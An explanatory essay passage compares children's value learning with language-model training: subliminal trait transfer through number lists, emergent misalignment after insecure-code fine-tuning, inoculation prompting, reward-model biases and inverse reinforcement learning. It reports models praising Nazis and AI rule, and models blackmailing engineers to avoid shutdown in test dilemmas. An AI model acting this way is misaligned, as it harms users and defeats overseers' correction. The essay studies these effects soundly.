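Because the signal depends on the parameters, a student with a different base model should learn much less from it. When Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano as the teacher, its numbers passed on preferences to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Preferences did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved version of a model.

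Skills can show the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a more skilled teacher's answers to ordinary instructions raised a student's letter-counting accuracy by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student from a different model family scored 9.5% after training on such answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. This student could learn the skill, since it reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it directly on letter counting.

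The theorem shows that a shared start is enough for some transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer can also happen without one. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, which come in versions with different starting parameters and pretraining data. The table shows how many students became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and by how much the typical one of these students exceeded its control.

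| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among these students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of pretraining data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

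A few students gained much more than the median. The largest gain between Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order was 61 points. Still, transfer was usually far weaker between different models, so the finding by Cloud and colleagues holds in a weaker form.

Tang and colleagues also tested which features of the numbers carry the preference. They replaced each number with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the teacher used it, which destroyed any pattern in the order. 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% survived in OLMo. Part of the signal is therefore how often the teacher uses each number. An infant might register such frequencies through statistical learning, but would have nothing to connect them with owls.

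In a language model, the connection seems to depend partly on arbitrary details of its parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student multiplied transfer by 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama. If the numbers carried a meaning that any good reader could work out, the noise should have weakened transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the trait to a direction in the model's internal activity. Adding activity in that direction most reliably helped a model predict the teacher's outputs when both were the same model.

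Subliminal learning has no known counterpart in a child watching a stranger, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the machine version of picking up an adult's tone of voice. The child does not start out with a copy of the stranger's brain, and nothing adjusts the child's brain until it would produce exactly what the stranger produced. The scowls in the preschool videos also had a meaning that most children could recognise, whereas the owl teacher's numbers mean nothing to any reader and have the strongest effect on an exact copy of the model that wrote them.

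### How reliable and how broad the effect is

Researchers disagreed during 2026 about whether subliminal learning is a general feature of training or a side effect of one technique, adapter training. Developers often add a small set of new parameters, called an adapter, to a model and train only those. An adapter's rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows in each part of the network.

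In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer with LoRA, a common type of adapter, was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. Transfer also depended heavily on context. One student trained with Qwen's default instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test included that instruction, but in only 12.9% when it didn't, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

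Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, disputed the result about rank. Adapters of different ranks need different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all free to change.

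Other ways of restricting how much a student could change also strengthened the effect, as did adding more examples. Feng and colleagues suspect that a restricted student cannot fit the numbers in a complicated way, so it learns a simple change that happens to include the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues found transfer without an adapter in a small Pythia model, so the effect can occur without one. But its size depends greatly on choices developers make for other reasons.

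A student model may not acquire exactly the trait its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how much the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers rose. In 75.3% of the tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own favourite. If the teacher's favourite was emerald, for example, the student's probability of answering "green" could rise more than its probability of answering "emerald". Testing only for the teacher's trait can therefore miss much of what the student has learned.

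Asking for a favourite can miss the effect in another way. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the name of the model, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in pictures too. When a student interpreted text for an image generator, the generator drew the student's animal more often than it did with the original model. The change clearly goes beyond one memorised answer. It is less clear that it amounts to adopting a value, because the generator would also draw more owls if training had made the concept of owls more active in the student without making the student prefer them.

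### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The owl numbers mean nothing to a reader, but other fine-tuning data contain one narrow kind of plainly bad behaviour and no statements about values in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

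The Decoder reported that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described answers that supported rule by AI, expressed admiration for the Nazis or gave dangerous advice. The model showed the narrow behavior it was trained on more often than this broader misalignment, writing insecure code 80% of the time, according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*.

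Models trained on 500 different examples showed little misalignment, while those trained on 6,000 showed a lot. Two control experiments helped identify what the models were responding to.

| What the user asks for in the training data | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help with code | Insecure code | About 20% |
| Ordinary help with code | Secure code | None |
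| Insecure code, for educational purposes such as a class | The same insecure code | None |

The control with secure code shows that fine-tuning on code does not by itself corrupt the model. The educational control is more revealing because the assistant's words were identical to those in the main experiment, and only the user's request made the code harmless. What the model learned therefore depended on whether the assistant was letting the user down, not just on whether the code was insecure.

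One explanation is that the model learned to represent different kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning moves it towards a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by finding a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent such a character, then blocking them throughout fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Blocking those directions reduced this to zero, while blocking an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

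The cause of emergent misalignment is still in dispute, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, and different training sets can produce different kinds of bad behaviour. A misaligned model also answers some questions worse than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. The model's existing habits therefore help determine where the misalignment appears.

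Children also draw broad conclusions about character from a little bad behaviour, but they can draw them about someone else, as the children in Kraków did about the cold man. A model fine-tuned on insecure code can't do this, because the examples are its own replies.

### Giving a reason for the same examples

The educational control suggested a way to prevent unwanted lessons without changing the examples themselves. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples with an added instruction that called for an unwanted trait, then tested the model without that instruction.

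In a simple demonstration, GPT-4.1 was trained on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included no instruction, it picked up both habits. When every example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model wrote in English but still often used capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it often wrote in Spanish but not in capitals.

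The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples greatly reduced bad answers to unrelated questions, while the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that described code with subtle errors also worked. A placebo with very similar wording but no mention of errors did not, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

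Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the examples less surprising to the model. Training penalises a model by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the response in the data. Suppose a helpful model gives a piece of insecure code a probability of 0.01, which makes the penalty 4.6. If an instruction to be malicious raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.69, which leaves much less pressure to change the model's general character.

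Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching a model an invented fact, that someone called Alice writes in capitals. The results fitted the explanation, because an instruction that relied on such a fact prevented the habit from spreading only after the model had learned the fact. They suggest that the request for educational code worked in the same way, by giving a reason for the flaws in the code.

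Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 also became somewhat misaligned after training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, whereas training on popular tastes had no such effect. The same instruction to be malicious reduced this misalignment too, which suggests that the model had treated unpopular tastes as evidence of bad character.

Infants were similarly less likely to copy a woman's use of her forehead when a blanket explained it. In both cases, a reason for the behaviour makes the learner less likely to adopt it in general. But the evidence that those infants thought about reasons is disputed, and the instruction can make the behaviour less surprising to a model without the model thinking about motives. The reason given to the model was also untrue, because nobody had set out to build an evil assistant.

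For a fairer comparison, researchers could tell preschoolers that someone had asked an adult to act unfriendly, then have them watch the adult scowl at one of two women. If children use reasons as these models do, they should be less likely to turn against that woman.

Inoculation does not remove the trait entirely. Inoculated models could still give broadly misaligned answers if the test included an instruction such as "You write insecure code". They may have learned to behave badly under certain conditions.

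### Demonstrations or stated reasons

Developers who want a model to acquire a value can show it good behaviour, explain why the behaviour is good, or do both. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's comparison of these approaches. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down, and it used this problem to study how well safety training carries over to new situations.

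According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of blackmail on one test from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the same responses also included the model's ethical reasoning. A dataset of 3 million tokens did as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely imitated the test. In the smaller dataset, an AI advised people who faced ethical dilemmas instead of facing one itself.

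This is good evidence that reasons add something to demonstrations, but it doesn't show that reasons work alone, because the responses with reasoning still demonstrated good behaviour. In a summary reprinted by MarketNews, Anthropic concludes that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone and that combining the two seems to work best. The blackmail test is also one company's measure of one kind of misconduct.

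The name or a short description of a value is a poor predictor of what training on it will do. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how its models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, then measured how strongly each trained model favoured each of the 66 when two values conflicted.

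Training a model on one value often changed how strongly it followed others. These changes hardly correlated with how similar the values' descriptions were (0.05). They correlated much more strongly with how similar the models' internal activity was as they gave responses for and against each value (0.45). Comparing the text of those responses also predicted the changes better than comparing descriptions, so examples of a value in use contain information that its description leaves out.

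These results are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues studied reasons included in the training material, while Liu, Bhatia and colleagues used descriptions to forecast the side effects of training. A developer could explain a value well to a model and still be surprised by what else the training changes.

Even when a preference is stated openly, how much of it passes from teacher to student depends on how it is written. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents saying that people love a certain animal most. Moving these statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher about as biased, but its students acquired much less of the preference. First-person statements gave the teacher a stronger preference than third-person ones, but less of it passed to the students.

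Children can also learn from a stated reason, as they did when a caller insulted the Gearoos. But no experiment with children has compared the same demonstration with and without an explanation the way Anthropic did. Such an experiment would help show whether parents who treat people fairly have more influence if they also explain why.

### Values carried by ratings and reward models

A rating contains even less information than a demonstration, since it shows only that one response is better than another. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether ratings alone could carry a hidden preference. A student model with no special preference wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge, another copy of the same model that had been told to love a certain animal, evaluated the lists.

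The researchers calculated how much more likely each list was under that instruction than under a neutral one. For each prompt, they labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the list with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on the pair. The student came to favour the judge's animal more than a control did. When the researchers swapped the labels, the student came to favour the animal less. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

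Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as carrying one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no. But the judge's preference also decided which two of the five lists went into the pair. There are 20 ways to choose a preferred and a rejected list from five, so each choice could carry up to about 4.3 bits, still far less than a full response written by a teacher.

The method also differed from ordinary judging because it compared the judge's probabilities under two instructions. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) came closer to normal practice. Its student models wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model with a preference for one animal scored each list. Reinforcement learning then made the higher-scoring lists more likely. The students received no text written by the judge.

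Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because of problems with the lists. They found a shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of the remaining 46. A typical shift made the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names only about 7% larger than under the other judge, and often it did not noticeably change the student's answers. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

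One of their checks raises doubts about whether such a trait is a preference. When a judge was told that it hated an animal instead of loving it, most of its leanings towards larger or smaller numbers stayed the same, so much of the signal came from the mere presence of the animal's name in the instruction. In further training runs, a judge told that it loved an animal shifted the student in five out of six settings, compared with three for hatred and two for a neutral mention. Attitude seems to have made some difference, but a student can move towards an animal's name without learning that anyone liked the animal.

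Human raters do not share a starting point with the model, so this route is unlikely to pass their preferences to it. Raters can influence the model more simply, by preferring responses whose content they like. But the reward model trained on their choices also inherits leanings from the pretrained language model it is built from.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models based on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models tended to score words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The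 difference was close to medium-sized (d of 0.40 to 0.43).

This gap also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma in the same way on the same set of about 77,000 preferences, so different raters did not cause it. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference before any instruction tuning, which suggests that it came from pretraining.

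In the main comparison, it took roughly 100,000 or more preferences to substantially reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma. That number did not close the gap between Qwen and either of them. Another team's reward models, trained by a somewhat different method, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences.

The leaning can affect a finished model twice. In the ideal form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the probability of a response y after training is proportional to

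P(y) × e^(βr)

where P(y) is its probability beforehand, r is its reward and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a model is already twice as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and that a reward model from the same family scores "love" one point higher. With β = 1, the odds rise from 2 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1. No rater need ever have compared the two words.

A child's starting point may also affect what the child learns from other people's approval, but researchers cannot give the same approval to children who differ only in their earlier experience. Christian and colleagues could give two models the same ratings, so they could trace the remaining difference to the models.

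### Control over the data and the starting point

Researchers who study families cannot raise copies of the same child with different mothers. Laboratory researchers can randomly assign children to watch different videos, but each child arrives with a different history, most of which the researchers don't know.

Researchers can use models to approximate the missing family experiment. Cloud and colleagues trained copies of one model on the outputs of different teachers. Tang and colleagues kept the starting parameters and changed the order of the pretraining data, then kept the order and changed the starting parameters. They also rebuilt the teacher's number lists so that only the frequencies remained. In a home, researchers could not remove every property of an adult's behaviour except how often it occurs.

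Such control matters most when the effect is small. Kim and Choi trained each pair of students from the same parameters and on the same prompts, but gave them judges with different favourite animals. Both students changed for many reasons unrelated to the animals, and the spread of these shared changes was 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect Kim and Choi were looking for. They could cancel the shared changes by comparing the two students. A psychologist who follows one child for several years has no second copy to compare, and could easily miss an influence of that relative size.

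Researchers can also repeat a model's whole training history. Nief and colleagues found that the strength of subliminal learning varied more with the random choices in generating the teacher's data than with those in training the student. They had to run the same experiment several times with the same model to discover this.

Researchers rarely have complete control in these experiments, because most begin with a model whose pretraining text they did not choose. Although the copies of the model start out identical, the researchers do not fully know what those copies have already learned. Emergent misalignment, for instance, seems to draw on characters that the model learned from its pretraining text.

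## Inferring values from observed choices

Fine-tuning a language model on number lists or insecure code can give it a new preference, but no step in the training infers what the data's author valued. Inverse reinforcement learning does this explicitly. It uses a person's actions to infer a reward function, which scores how desirable each situation or action is. In 2025, a team that included Andrew Meltzoff, one of the psychologists behind the preschool video experiments, proposed it as a way for AI to absorb a community's values much as a child does.

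### From choices to numbers

Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. A developer supplies the reward function, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. In one common version of the inverse method, set out by Abbeel and Ng in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the researcher first lists the features that might matter. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features:

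R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses a partner for a sharing game. Feature f₁ could be 1 if the partner belongs to group A and 0 if not, and f₂ could be 1 if the partner shared last time and 0 if not. The program has to find the weights w₁ and w₂.

It also needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. Researchers usually use the softmax rule, which makes better options more likely but not certain, as in the calculation about Squirrel's toys:

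P(A) = e^(βR(A)) ÷ (e^(βR(A)) + e^(βR(B)))

where β is the person's sensitivity to differences in reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always take the better option. Rearranging the rule gives

β × (R(A) − R(B)) = ln(P(A) ÷ P(B))

If someone picks the partner from group A 70% of the time and β is 1, the difference in value is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. The choices determine only this difference, so values of 0.85 and 0 fit them exactly as well as 10.85 and 10.

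Varied choices can separate the weights. Suppose the 70% comes from choices in which neither partner had shared last time, so w₁ is 0.85. Suppose also that the same person picks the partner from group A 46% of the time when only the partner from group B had shared. The difference is now ln(0.46 ÷ 0.54), or −0.16, so w₂ is about 1.01. This person cares slightly more about generosity than about group. If everyone who shared had belonged to group A, the choices could not have shown which of the two mattered.

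In a task with many steps, a program can't infer people's values directly from how often they make each choice. It starts with a candidate reward function, computes how someone with those values would behave, and adjusts the function until the computed behavior is close to what people did.

### Learning to share onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used this method to teach AI agents how altruistic two groups of people were. They recruited 300 US adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player controlled a chef who had 60 seconds to make as much onion soup as possible. A second chef, in the other half of the kitchen, had to walk further to fetch onions. The player could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this took time away from making soup. Players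 did not know that the second chef was a bot. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

Earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist, so the researchers expected Latino players to share more. In the first round they did, giving away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White players (p < .001).

The standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average, were 0.28 and 0.21. The groups therefore differed by about 0.42 standard deviations (d = 0.42), a small-to-medium effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino player would have shared more than a randomly chosen White player about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This is only a rough guide, because nobody can share fewer than zero onions. Group membership accounted for about 4% of the variation in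 sharing.

The researchers then trained one agent on the Latino players' first-round data and another on the White players'. The data consisted of 2,958 trips with an onion, of which 476 ended at the bridge and the rest at the player's own pot. The program described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, such as the chef's position relative to the stove and whether the other chef had an onion. A small neural network combined these numbers into a reward, in place of a simple weighted sum. For comparison, the researchers trained a third agent only on trips that ended at the bridge and a fourth only on trips that ended at the pot.

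As expected, the agent trained on Latino players valued sharing more than the one trained on White players, and both fell between the two comparison agents. The researchers then created six new kitchens by moving the onions, counters and starting positions. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. With no further training, the agent trained on Latino players valued sharing more than the one trained on White players in all six.

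### From onions to money

In the most ambitious test, the researchers applied two of the values learned in the cooking task to decisions about money. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent.

| Data the agent learned from | Value of the other agent having money | Value of having money itself |
|---|---|---|
| Only trips to the player's own pot | 0 | 1 |
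| White players | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino players | 0.27 | 1 |
| Only trips to the bridge | 1 | 1 |

The agent trained on Latino players donated more often than the one trained on White players. In the examples the researchers give, agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

However, the researchers, rather than the agents, made the link between onions and money. They changed "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". Much of the result then followed from the setup. The poorer agent spent an average of 1.2 units a step and earned only about 0.25, so it was nearly always broke without donations. An agent that values the other's solvency at 0.27 has more reason to donate than one that values it at 0.08. The test shows that a reward function can be used in a new task, but not that the agents had learned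 a general idea of altruism.

No people played the donation game either, so there is no evidence that Latino players would have given more money than White ones. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and say the agents would be culturally misaligned if their choices didn't match people's. They cite research in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If the framing of one game can change how people share, values learned from how people share onions may not predict how they share money.

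The comparison with children is also only an analogy, because every player was an adult and the study did not test how children learn. According to the University of Washington, the study was inspired by earlier research in which 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism than other children. In the same account, Meltzoff says that children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". That description fits the preschool experiments better than this one, because the preschoolers saw how an adult felt about a person, while the program only had data on where players carried their onions.

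### What the agent learned from

A player who keeps every onion may be selfish, but may also have missed the calls for help or not understood how the bridge worked. The tutorial required players to move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup, but apparently not to use the bridge. The agents learned from the first round, when players had the least experience.

Later rounds suggest that sharing depended on more than lasting cultural values. In the second round, players moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and a bot gave onions to half of them. In the third round, they returned to the easier side. Players who had received help shared significantly more than in the first round, while the others shared about as much as before. Receiving help may have made players feel generous or shown them what the bridge was for. By the third round, the difference between Latino and White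 players was no longer significant.

The two groups also differed in ways other than culture. Men shared more than women, and 48% of the Latino players were men, compared with 22% of the White players. Latino players still shared significantly more when the researchers adjusted for gender, age and politics, but the agents learned from the unadjusted data. The researchers' estimates of the gender effect imply that the gender imbalance could explain between a quarter and a half of the raw gap, so part of what the agents learned, and the researchers labelled as cultural, may have been a gender difference.

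### Does training on an average build in a stereotype?

An agent trained on a group's pooled behaviour learns the values of an imaginary average member, who may not resemble anyone in the group. About 16% of all onion trips ended at the bridge, but this pooled figure doesn't show whether everyone shared roughly one onion in six or one player in six shared every onion and the rest shared none.

Whether the average becomes a stereotype depends on how developers use it. If they place an agent in a kitchen and it learns from the people who cook there, the average describes those people, and the agent can keep adjusting. But if they give someone an agent tuned to "Latino values" because of that person's ethnicity, they are using a group average to predict an individual. Only 4% of the variation is tied to group, so such predictions would often be wrong. Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, told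 the University of Washington that a company could fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. This is closer to the second use, although a whole country or region gives the agent more to learn from than a single label does.

A better approach would be to use the group average only as a first guess and let the agent revise it as it watches the person it works with. Individuals in this study differed so much that the guess should soon stop mattering.

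Oliveira and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could learn prejudice and discrimination if these are common in the group it observes. They cite as a precedent the experiments on children who acquire bias from adults, and suggest filtering what the agent learns from and what it does. A filter can block behaviour that its designers recognise as discriminatory, but it would have more trouble with a small, consistent preference for one kind of partner, because no single choice would look wrong.

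### Adults who learned a player's bias

Two sets of experiments published in 2024 show how such a preference can pass from one adult to another. In *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning* (Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues, 2024), participants read descriptions of two groups based on stereotypes of White and Black Americans. One group was said to come from a wealthy, safe place and be known for honesty, and the other to come from a poor place with a lot of crime and be known for dishonesty. The participants then played 160 rounds of a game in which they picked one of two players and saw whether that player shared a point. Individual players shared between 30% and 70% of the time, but the two groups were equally generous on average.

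Participants learned which players were generous but still favoured the group with the better reputation, even when the researchers told them that the descriptions were unreliable stereotypes and made them pass a quiz on ignoring the descriptions. In one experiment, 87 people also decided, with no time limit, how much money to entrust to each player, and the stereotypes had no significant effect on these decisions.

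Other participants then watched recordings of these choices and their results. They knew there were two groups, but had not read the descriptions. When they made their own choices for money, they favoured the same group as the people they had watched. This happened in two experiments, with 124 and 154 observers.

The preference weakened as it passed from person to person. The estimated effect of a player's group on people's choices fell from 0.79 among those who had read the stereotypes to 0.32 among their observers in one pair of experiments, and from 0.44 to 0.19 in another. Part of this drop may be noise, because observers also responded less to the players' generosity. If each further step kept about 40% of the effect, someone who watched an observer would acquire only about a sixth of the original bias, and the bias would soon fade unless people kept encountering the stereotype elsewhere.

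*Transmission of social bias through observational learning* examined the observers more closely, in six experiments with 1,550 adults. The two projects share several researchers and apparently some of the recorded players, so they are not independent evidence. The model that best fitted the observers' choices has this form, where Q is the value the observer gives to a player:

new Q = Q + α(R − Q) + κ(A − Q)

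R is 1 if the player shared and 0 if not. A is 1 if the demonstrator chose that player. The learning rates α and κ set how much the observer learns from each. On average, observers in the first experiment learned about twice as much from what the player did as from whom the demonstrator chose.

Suppose α is 0.2, κ is 0.1 and a player's value starts at 0.5. If the demonstrator chooses this player and the player shares, the value rises to 0.65. Without the last term it would be 0.60. If the player does not share, the value falls to 0.45 instead of 0.40. Being chosen adds 0.05 in both cases, so the group that the demonstrator chooses more often gains value even if it is no more generous.

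In the third experiment, observers saw only demonstrators with a fairly strong bias, who chose the favoured group 63% of the time. The observers then chose that group 61% of the time. With a sensitivity of 1, the softmax rule converts these figures to value differences of 0.55 and 0.45.

An inverse reinforcement learning program that observed the same demonstrators could correctly infer that they valued one group more. Developers could use this knowledge of the bias to predict the demonstrators' behavior or to warn others about them. If they instead gave the inferred reward function to an agent as its own goal, as Oliveira and colleagues did with altruism, the agent would adopt the bias. A more accurate inference would make the agent reproduce the bias more closely.

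The human observers made a different mistake by attributing their preference to how the players had behaved. Seeing what both players in each pair would have done did not weaken the preference. In the fifth experiment, observers noticed that the demonstrator favoured one group but still misjudged how often each group shared.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers told some observers that a computer had picked the players at random, and these observers still acquired the bias. Random picks are uninformative, so someone reasoning like the children who watched Squirrel take toys from a box would have ignored them. The researchers suggest that observers may treat the computer as a person, or pay more attention to whichever player it selects.

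The correlation between the demonstrator's bias and the observer's still depended on what the observer believed about the demonstrator. In the sixth experiment, it was 0.51 when observers believed the demonstrator had done well on a reasoning test and 0.30 when they believed the demonstrator had done badly. Preschoolers similarly learn more from a speaker who has been accurate.

### Many values fit the same behaviour

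Inverse reinforcement learning depends on an assumption about how values lead to choices, and behaviour alone cannot show whether that assumption is right. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the person acts perfectly, and found that a large set of reward functions still fits the behaviour. One of them gives every action a reward of zero, which makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour look much better than the alternatives. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the behaviour does not prove that the chosen function is correct.

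The softmax rule excludes the all-zero answer in the group example, because someone who valued both groups equally would choose each group half the time. But a different assumption about the person would change the values we infer.

| Assumption about someone who picks group A 70% of the time | What the choices imply |
|---|---|
| Usually picks the better option, with a sensitivity of 1 | Values A more, by 0.85 |
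| Usually picks the better option, with a sensitivity of 10 | Values A more, by 0.085 |
| Usually picks the worse option, with a sensitivity of −1 | Values B more, by 0.85 |
| Picks A 70% of the time out of habit, whatever its value | Nothing about what the person values |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalised this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and errors. They show that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is very short, since the planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway.

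The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and planner. They argue that this remedy fails for two reasons.

The opposite values can explain a person's behaviour almost as simply. If we start with a plausible account of someone's values and planner and reverse both, the person hates what they seemed to love and always aims for what they hate. The behaviour is identical, and a program describing the account needs only an extra instruction or two to reverse the signs.

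Some absurd accounts of a person's values are also simpler than the plausible one. Any correct account has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. An account that lists the behaviour and adds "this person values doing exactly this" needs hardly anything more. A realistic account also needs information about which actions were mistakes and how large each one was. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account must treat this effect as an error and include its size for chocolate and for wine.

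The argument about opposite values is the stronger of the two because it requires only a programming language in which reversing a sign is easy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and support this with examples of people disagreeing about what is rational.

Watching a person for longer does not solve the problem, because the argument already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person would do. Yet people judge one another's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

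Children would need such assumptions too. The preschoolers in the video experiments could tell which woman the actor preferred only because they took a smile as a sign of liking. Expressions give a child evidence that choices do not provide, but behaviour alone does not establish what a smile means.

### Attempts to narrow the possibilities

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that these inferences are safe if people follow the softmax rule and the agent stays in the situation where it learned. Several reward functions may still fit people's choices, but they all rank the possible ways of behaving in the same order, so it doesn't matter which one the agent uses.

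The guarantee no longer holds once the agent moves to a situation that works even slightly differently. In the original kitchen, an onion left on the bridge reliably gives the other chef a chance to pick it up. Players who want the other chef to have onions and players who just like to answer a call for help would therefore behave alike. If onions sometimes rolled off the bridge, only players who wanted the chef to have them would look for another way to help. An agent that learned from the original kitchen could have either value. Transfer may still succeed, and the agents did keep their order in all six new kitchens. But this ambiguity is another reason for caution about the donation game, which was based on the assumption that players cared about what the other chef had.

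Cao, Cohen and Szpruch propose observing the same person in several environments. They prove that sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about the person's values if behaviour follows a softmax-type rule. For example, an observer could watch the players in a kitchen with an unreliable bridge. This helps when the observer knows how the person turns values into actions, but not when that is also unknown, because a person with opposite values and an opposite planner would behave identically in every environment.

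Other researchers try to describe people's errors more accurately, and those errors can even help reveal what people value. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person always steers away from a hole, whichever of two prizes they value more. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to head for the bigger prize, which reveals their preference, but only to an observer who knows they are overoptimistic. According to Skalse and Abate, the same research found that a wrong model of people's errors can lead to large mistakes about their values, and that a more accurate model reduces those mistakes.

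A program could instead learn people's errors from data, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They learned how people plan and what they value in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

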